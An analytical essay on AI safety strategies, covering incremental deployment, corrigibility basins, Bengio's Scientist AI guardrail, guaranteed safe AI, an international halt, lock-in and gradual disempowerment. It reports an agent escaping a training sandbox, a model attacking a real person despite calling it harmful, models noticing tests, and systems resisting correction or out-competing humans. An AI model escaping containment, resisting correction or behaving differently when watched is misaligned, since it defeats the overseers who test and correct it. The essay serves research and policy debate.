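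The UK AI Security Institute replayed a similar incident for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though, when asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. At OpenAI, an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate it from other systems. The company says it then paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

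The incidents gave developers much of what the incremental strategy is meant to provide. They learned, with limited damage, that their enclosures did not fully contain the models and that a model's stated views on harm were a poor guide to its behavior. Kaplan also traced some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty reinforcement-learning tasks, which engineers can repair.

It is less clear that they have corrected the behaviour. In the Institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The models may have become more careful, or only better at recognising a test. To tell which, evaluators need results from situations that the models believe are real, and those situations are dangerous to create.

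### Failures that testing does not reveal

John Wentworth raised a similar fear in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022). In most fields, he writes, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that also works for making AI do what people intend, humanity will probably survive. Catastrophe is therefore most likely where the method fails, and he thinks researchers should concentrate on those cases.

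Two of the failures Wentworth describes were already familiar. Capability might leap so suddenly that the first system of its kind has to be right, or a model might behave well during tests to deceive its testers. He puts more weight on ordinary failures. In one example, an executive who wants fewer software errors pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive can no longer see it. Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback hides problems in the same way, because it rewards whatever looks good to the people who rate the answers.

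In other cases nobody knows what to look for. Someone might ask an AI model for a cheap fusion generator, test it and share the plans without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol worked well in engines, and its damage to people took decades to appear. Raising limits in smaller steps doesn't help when harm takes that long to appear. DePuy's hip implant went through two rounds of clearance before five-year failure rates were available.

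AI models could suggest what to test, but Wentworth doubts that people could always judge the advice. He imagines a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser says the powder will explode, another says the enemy is performing a ritual to see from afar, and the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right. The same problem applies to Kaplan's hope that monitors will keep up with the models they watch, since people have to be able to check the monitors.

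Wentworth shows how trial and error could fail but doesn't show how likely it is to fail. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o came from the kind of training he distrusts, yet users noticed the problem and the company withdrew the update within days. He may also worry too little about the cases where trial and error works. Someone still has to stop when a test goes badly, and the revisions to company frameworks suggest that a company under competitive pressure may not.

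### Whether a nearly correctable AI stays correctable

Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems would help with their own correction. They call a system corrigible if it does not resist when people try to change it or shut it down. In 2017 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction". In his view, a nearly corrigible system would help its developers find its remaining faults, so each round of correction would bring it closer to what they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, counters that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being altered, so a system whose goals are slightly wrong would tend to resist having them corrected.

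In a simple model, a system starts with a fault of size 2. Each round of correction halves the fault and the next, more capable version adds 1, so the fault returns to 2 every round. A system that started at 2.8 would drift down towards 2. If a system with a fault above 3 resists, so that correction removes only a tenth, then a system that starts above 3 never drifts down to 2, and the basin ends at 3.

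- A single large advance that adds 2.5 instead of 1 takes the fault from 2 to 3.5. Even if later steps are small again, it then grows to 4.2, 4.7 and eventually close to 10.
- If developers can see only half of each fault, correction removes a quarter instead of half. The fault grows from 2 to 2.5, 2.9 and 3.2, and the system leaves the basin although every step was small.

The first case supports Christiano's argument for small steps, and the second is Wentworth's objection. Nobody knows the real values, or whether resistance would begin at a clear point. The incremental strategy works only if a basin exists and the tests are good enough to keep systems inside it.

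One reply to the pessimists is that developers can improve the parts of a safety system by trial and error even if they cannot risk a failure of the whole. They can find out whether a sandbox leaks without putting a dangerous model in it. They can have people or weaker models attempt forbidden actions and count how many a monitor catches, or plant a known fault in a small model and see whether auditors find it. Failures in these trials do little harm. An ordinary check of the connection could likewise have caught the configuration mistake behind the four Anthropic incidents.

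Parts that work separately can still fail together. Boeing's software was dangerous because it relied on one sensor and pilots did not know about it. Similarly, a monitor that catches a weak model may miss a strong one. Testing parts separately reduces how much has to work the first time, but does not eliminate it.

### A ceiling on capability leaves designs open

All these limits restrict what a model can do. Unlike a rule that keeps new designs close to existing ones, they need not restrict how developers build it. This matters for the worry that cautious oversight keeps AI at a local optimum, because a company under a capability ceiling may try a completely different kind of AI as long as the result is not too powerful.

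A capability ceiling can even make bold designs easier to try. A weak model of an unfamiliar kind can do less harm than a strong one, so a developer can justify trying it with much less confidence that it will succeed. A successful trial below the ceiling would give overseers some evidence about a kind of design they otherwise know nothing about, though it would not prove that the design is safe above the ceiling.

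The choice of measure can undo this advantage. Perplexity suits models that learn by predicting the next word. A safer design that learned in some other way might have a very poor score, or none, and overseers would not know which side of the limit it was on. Tests of what the finished model can do apply to any design. Similarly, a monitorability standard that required a readable chain of thought would exclude a model that wrote none, even if engineers could inspect its inner workings directly. A standard that specified what overseers must be able to detect would admit both kinds of model.

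Allowing safer designs does not give anyone a reason to pay for them. Companies under a capability limit can expect it to rise, so they may prefer to refine familiar models and be ready when it does. This is one reason some critics want to halt the current way of building AI or replace it.

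## Proposals to stop or replace the current way of building AI

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind current AI models, attributes the danger to training models first to imitate people and then to please them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would only estimate what is true. Other critics want developers to prove that a system is safe before using it, or want governments to stop the development of more capable AI. Each proposal would require an abrupt change that nobody has tried at full scale, and each faces its own obstacle.

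### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio's alternative is called Scientist AI, and he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would be trained. Software first turns ordinary text into records of who said what. For example, an advertisement for a food supplement becomes "this company stated on this date that the supplement works". Only direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proven statements enter the data as facts.

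The Predictor, the part that answers questions, then learns to explain these records. To explain the advertisement, it has to consider whether the supplement works and other explanations, such as the company's wish to sell it. Suppose half of all supplements work, and companies claim success for 90 per cent of those that work and 60 per cent of those that don't. A model that imitates companies will produce claims of success for 75 per cent of supplements. Given a company's claim, the Predictor should assign a probability of only 60 per cent that the supplement works, because 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6.

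That 60 per cent is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from prior beliefs and the data. The Predictor is trained to match this probability as closely as possible. For harder questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of an argument, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is.

Developers must also never reward the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail can come true by making customers withdraw their money. A system rewarded for forecasts that came true could therefore learn to issue alarming ones. Bengio and colleagues would freeze the data before each training run, so the effects of earlier forecasts could enter only as ordinary records in a later run.

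### How it would guard other systems

The Predictor would not act, but separate software could use it to decide whether an AI agent may. The software compares the probability *p* of a specified harm if the action goes ahead with the probability if it does not. It measures both in log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and blocks the action when

log-odds of harm if allowed − log-odds of harm if blocked ≥ α.

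With α at 0.5, this guardrail blocks an action that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million, a difference of 0.69 on a natural logarithmic scale. Twenty actions that each add 0.4 would all pass, yet together they could raise the probability from one in a million to about three in a thousand. Chains of medical devices allow the same kind of drift. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the total for the whole series of actions to stay below a second limit, but they leave the details of dividing that total among actions to future work. The rule also depends on blocking being safe, which it would not be for a system landing an aircraft.

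A guardrail is much easier to introduce than a complete replacement for current AI. A company could run it alongside its existing monitor, much as Google ran Rust alongside C, and remove it if it performed badly. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers could get honesty largely by changing the training objective, which would also make replacing current AI easier than it sounds.

### Why Bengio expects it to be safe

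Training might accidentally produce a Predictor that conceals dangers from the guardrail. The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the chance of this:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *E* × *R*.

A huge number of untrained Predictors with random settings could be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *E* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* is one in a trillion and *E* is 1,000, training produces a dangerous Predictor at most one time in a billion.

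The proof is short, so the case for safety depends almost entirely on *E* and *R* being small, and nobody can calculate either. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because the harms they consider require many errors in the same direction. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, which would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each user. If each of these 10,000 errors independently had a 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance of them all happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

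They offer that number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. A single blind spot could cause all the errors at once, just as one tsunami disabled several generators at Fukushima. If one Predictor in 1,000 underestimated a certain kind of emotional harm everywhere, *R* would be at least one in 1,000, however many conversations the harm required. Researchers can search for dangerous Predictors, and finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

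*E* may be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. This is a good reason to expect less deliberate manipulation from a Predictor than from a model rewarded for its effects on people, but danger and accuracy could still be linked by accident.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. People would still have to define the harm to avoid. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve all of alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. They argue that their definition can be rougher because they use it only in the guardrail, not in training.

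The main practical barrier is lost capability. Customers pay for AI that writes programs and carries out tasks, and the safety argument doesn't cover those abilities. A company that used only the Predictor would probably lose customers to one that sold agents. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail on an agent avoids much of this loss but doesn't change the agent itself.

LawZero was still at an early stage in late 2026. It began in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's Canadian magazine article *How to keep AI in check?*. The 2026 paper gives requirements for preparing the data but no finished algorithm. One experiment on LawZero's research page tests whether existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters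 can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. This may help researchers find out whether a model can tell that it is in training, but it does not test Scientist AI itself.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Developers could also check a finished system or plan, whatever training produced it. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

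- A world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to what it does.
- A safety specification states precisely what must not happen.
- A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails.

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir that overflows at a level of 100. In the world model, rivers raise the level by at most 5 an hour. Open gates lower it by 8 an hour but take an hour to open. The specification forbids an overflow. The AI proposes to check the level every hour and open the gates once it reaches 90. In the worst case, the level is just under 90 at one check, just under 95 at the next, and just under 100 when the gates finish opening. It then falls by 3 an hour. An engineer can accept this proof without trusting the AI.

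The proof does not cover a storm that raises the level by 7 an hour, which would take the level to almost 104. The AI could also flood a village downstream by releasing water too suddenly, without violating the specification, which covers only the reservoir.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for a world model that covers every relevant effect and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. But a more cautious model allows fewer plans. If engineers allow for rivers that add 7 an hour, the gates must open at 86, so the reservoir stores less water. If they allow for 9, the gates cannot keep up and no plan passes. Overestimating *L* slows a safe search algorithm in much the same way.

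A world model needs only as much detail as the system's use requires, so the approach is far more practical for a system that manages a reservoir than for an assistant that can do anything on the internet. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded research on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to develop tools for particular applications such as electricity grids.

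Researchers disagree about how far AI could learn the world model itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that this is becoming feasible, citing models whose errors researchers can measure. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) cautions that accurate predictions do not make a system safe, because mistakes in its observations, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions. Error measurements are also reliable only for situations similar to those tested, and an AI system that tries something new may end up in a different one.

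### What AI-written proofs change

Writing proofs used to be a large part of the work of verification. In October 2026, Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to write 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

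韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification, once took 15 people six years. With AI, a team led from Tsinghua University proved that theorem and three others in about 994,000 lines between January and August 2026. Axiom's agents then wrote about 350 times as many lines a day, although more lines do not necessarily mean more mathematics. Nine days after the classification, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

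The agents also found mistakes that human readers had missed. Most were minor, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to find another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The checker matters as much as the agents, because it lets mathematicians rely on 43 million lines that no one will read.

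Making proofs easier to produce reduces only one part of the work that guaranteed safe AI requires. Suppose a safety case takes 100 units of work: 60 for the proof, 25 for the world model and 15 for the specification. If AI cuts the proof to 1 unit, the total falls to 41. Further improvements in proving could then save at most 1 more unit, because the other 40 go to the world model and the specification.

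Mathematicians had agreed on what a finite simple group is long before Axiom began, but there is no such agreement on how to define "harm" or "loss of human control". Even in mathematics, 韩 lists faithfulness to the original sources among the main difficulties, and the Tsinghua system passes doubtful cases to people. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from a definition, but not that the definition captures what people meant. A proof also can't establish how much rain will fall, which someone has to measure.

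AI can help with these tasks too, by drafting specifications and suggesting effects that a world model has left out. People would still have to judge the drafts, and, as John Wentworth worries, they may not know enough to judge an AI's advice. Disagreements between independently drafted specifications could reveal problems, but the specifications might all omit the same danger.

Software is the most promising place to start, because a computer's behaviour is much easier to describe than a society's. For example, "this program cannot open a network connection" is a precise requirement. Developers could use AI-written proofs to strengthen the enclosures in which they test dangerous models. However, such a proof would not have prevented the four Anthropic incidents if its world model had wrongly assumed that the machines were offline.

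### The case for an international halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers do not know how to give an AI system the goals they intend. In their view, a system far more capable than people would pursue whatever goals training gave it, and humanity would not survive to correct the mistake. They therefore call on governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide.

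*Against Muddling Through*, a series of essays responding to reactions to the book, criticises plans to let AI do most of the alignment work. It divides its case into seven claims so that readers can say which ones they reject. These include the claims that good behaviour is a smaller target than intelligence, that current language models are already badly misaligned, and that AI companies lack the tools to correct their course. The series concludes that developers will not get "docile, brilliant AIs" before they solve alignment.

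Much of the dispute depends on the series' claim that no AI will be smart enough to solve alignment yet too weak to rebel. If AI could do the necessary research at a capability of 60 and escape control at 70, developers who raised capability by 5 at a time would get the help they need before the danger arrived. A single step from 58 to 73 would skip the safe interval. If the series is right, AI will be able to escape before it can do the research, so steps of any size lead to danger before a solution.

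Axiom's agents completed an enormous expert task under human direction, which is some evidence against this claim. But mathematicians could check the agents' work with Lean, and nothing comparable exists for most alignment research. Better monitoring could also raise the point at which a system escapes. The claim is therefore more plausible for research that people cannot check, and nobody knows how much of alignment research that is.

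Incidents in 2026 support the view that current models are misaligned in some situations, but they provide mixed evidence on whether companies can correct course. OpenAI paused training after one of its agents escaped, but it had incentives to resume, and a pause by one company does not stop the others.

A halt would require governments to agree on which training to forbid, track the necessary chips, inspect data centres and respond to violations. They would also need to decide what evidence would end the halt. The United States and China would have to take part, because their companies build most of the leading models.

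A fixed limit on computing power would weaken as methods improve, as the thresholds in AI laws do. Suppose governments forbid training runs that use more than a thousandth of the computing power a dangerous model would need today. If research cuts that requirement by two-thirds each year, the margin disappears in a little over six years. If governments slow research so that the requirement falls by a fifth each year, the margin lasts about 31 years. A long halt would therefore have to restrict research as well as chips, and research is much harder to inspect.

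Critics object that a country could cheat and gain a decisive advantage, so the most careful countries would lose the most. Supporters can reply that only a few manufacturers make advanced chips and that large data centres are hard to hide. This makes cheating on today's scale difficult, but the reply is weaker if dangerous training later needs only a small data centre.

The lost benefits are easier to foresee. A halt could delay new medicines, and the shutdowns of German and Japanese nuclear reactors show that people can die from what replaces a feared technology. If new development halted, people would presumably keep using existing AI models. Those models have serious faults, but developers would have time to fix them.

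The inequality for a worthwhile jump, *qG* > *C* + *pH*, helps explain why the two sides rarely persuade each other. If continued development has even a modest chance of killing everyone, the gain from avoiding that, *G*, is enormous. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10 per cent. Someone who accepts that estimate can support a halt even if *C* is very large, provided the halt has a fair chance of working. Those who think the danger is speculative will give most weight to *C* and to the risk, *pH*, that enforcement leads to war.

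### Why an arrangement might last

A halt or a new design would be easier to defend if people could abandon it once it proved mistaken. So far, institutions have changed partly because rulers die, successors disagree, soldiers refuse orders and rivals invade. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change. An AI system does not age, its operators can store exact copies of its goals in many places, and an AI police force could enforce rules that human officers would not. William MacAskill likewise argues in his work on persistent path dependence that choices made around the arrival of such AI could shape the very distant future.

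Digital copying could plausibly preserve a set of goals for a very long time. Suppose each copy of the goals has a 1 per cent chance of corruption every year, and the operators compare all the copies annually and restore the majority version. Most of the copies would be corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years if there were five copies, and less than once in a trillion years if there were 15.

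This calculation again assumes that errors are independent, but a war could destroy every copy. Exact storage would also preserve any mistake in the original goals, and it would not determine how an old goal applies to a new situation. The operators could restart an early copy of the AI and ask it, but it might not understand the world after centuries of change.

Permanent lock-in also requires AI that reliably does what its operators want, which Bengio, Yudkowsky and Soares say developers do not yet know how to build. The operators must also be strong enough that no rival can overturn their arrangement. The argument shows that very long lock-in may become possible, but it is weak evidence that lock-in is likely. Stability would not always be bad, since people might want a ban on slavery to last forever.

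### Losing influence a little at a time

People could lose control of their societies even if no one seizes power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

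Each change could look reasonable, such as a company replacing some staff because AI is cheaper, or a ministry letting AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. Suppose human labour supplies 80 per cent of a government's revenue and that share shrinks by a twentieth each year. No single year would cause much alarm, but after 30 years the share would be about 17 per cent. By then, people who wanted to reverse the change might have too little influence to do so.

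Most pensioners do not work, yet politicians court them, so political influence does not always depend on work. People who own shares in AI companies could also keep an income, and honest AI advisers might warn voters if they were losing influence. But pensioners keep their influence through elections, which governments have so far had several reasons to respect. Some states that live on oil revenue have been able to ignore their citizens, while Norway, which also produces oil, has remained a democracy. Economic dependence on citizens is therefore probably one of several supports for their influence, and whether the others could replace it would depend partly on how fast the change happened.

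The essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* grants a series of optimistic assumptions, including fairly kind AI systems, informative experiments and good defences. It argues that most biological humans would still probably die or die out some 10 to 80 years later, unless AI systems establish permanent safeguards early. It attributes this to selection, because digital minds can copy and modify themselves, and those that grab the most resources will have the most descendants.

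If one in a million AI systems belonged to an aggressive line that grew 10 per cent faster each month than all the others, that line would make up half of the total in about 12 years. Friendly AI systems might agree to stop it, as the essay accepts, but they would have to act while they were still dominant.

The economist Robin Hanson objects that preventing this would require an absurd amount of power over everyone else, and could block valuable changes along with harmful ones. The essay agrees and gives this as the reason the problem is hard. One reader replied that he had not seen a plausible good outcome with such a power in charge either. He pointed out that someone who saw a steam engine in 1712 could not have foreseen most of its consequences, and that a plan to control them might have made matters worse.

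In his reply, he revives Lindblom's case for small steps, which is persuasive as long as people can still correct the mistakes they discover. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they can. But a strong safeguard against slow decline could itself be the lock-in that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

### Which courses keep a way back

Both bold and cautious courses can become hard to reverse, for different reasons.

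| Course | What people could return to | What could prevent a return |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Earlier monitors | Companies dismantle their other safeguards |
| Proofs for one system, such as a reservoir | Human operators | Operators lose their skills |
| International halt | AI development from where it stopped | Members cannot dissolve or overrule the treaty body |
| One international AI project | Several separate developers | The project becomes too powerful to challenge |
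| More capable AI in small steps | The previous model | Society depends on the new model, or the model resists |

The guardrail and the narrow proof are the easiest proposals to undo, because people can try them on one system while leaving others unchanged. They would become riskier if every company adopted the same Predictor and removed its own monitors, since one blind spot would then affect them all. Companies could keep an older monitor running as a backup, at extra cost.

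A halt leaves open the option of building superintelligence later, while building it may be irreversible. This is a strong argument for a halt if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. But methods that accumulate unused during a halt could be applied all at once when work resumes, as could happen when a cap on pretraining ends, so a halt should come with a plan for resuming in stages.

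A single international project would remove the competition that has led AI companies to weaken their own rules. But it would put the most capable AI under one authority, which could use it to stay in power. This proposal comes closer than the other bold ones to the conditions for long-lasting lock-in.

A treaty halting AI development would be easier to leave if its members had to renew it every few years and kept chips and inspectors in several countries, but either measure would also make it easier for one government to break the halt. A treaty that no member can leave would stop AI development more reliably, but nobody could correct the treaty body if it abused its power.
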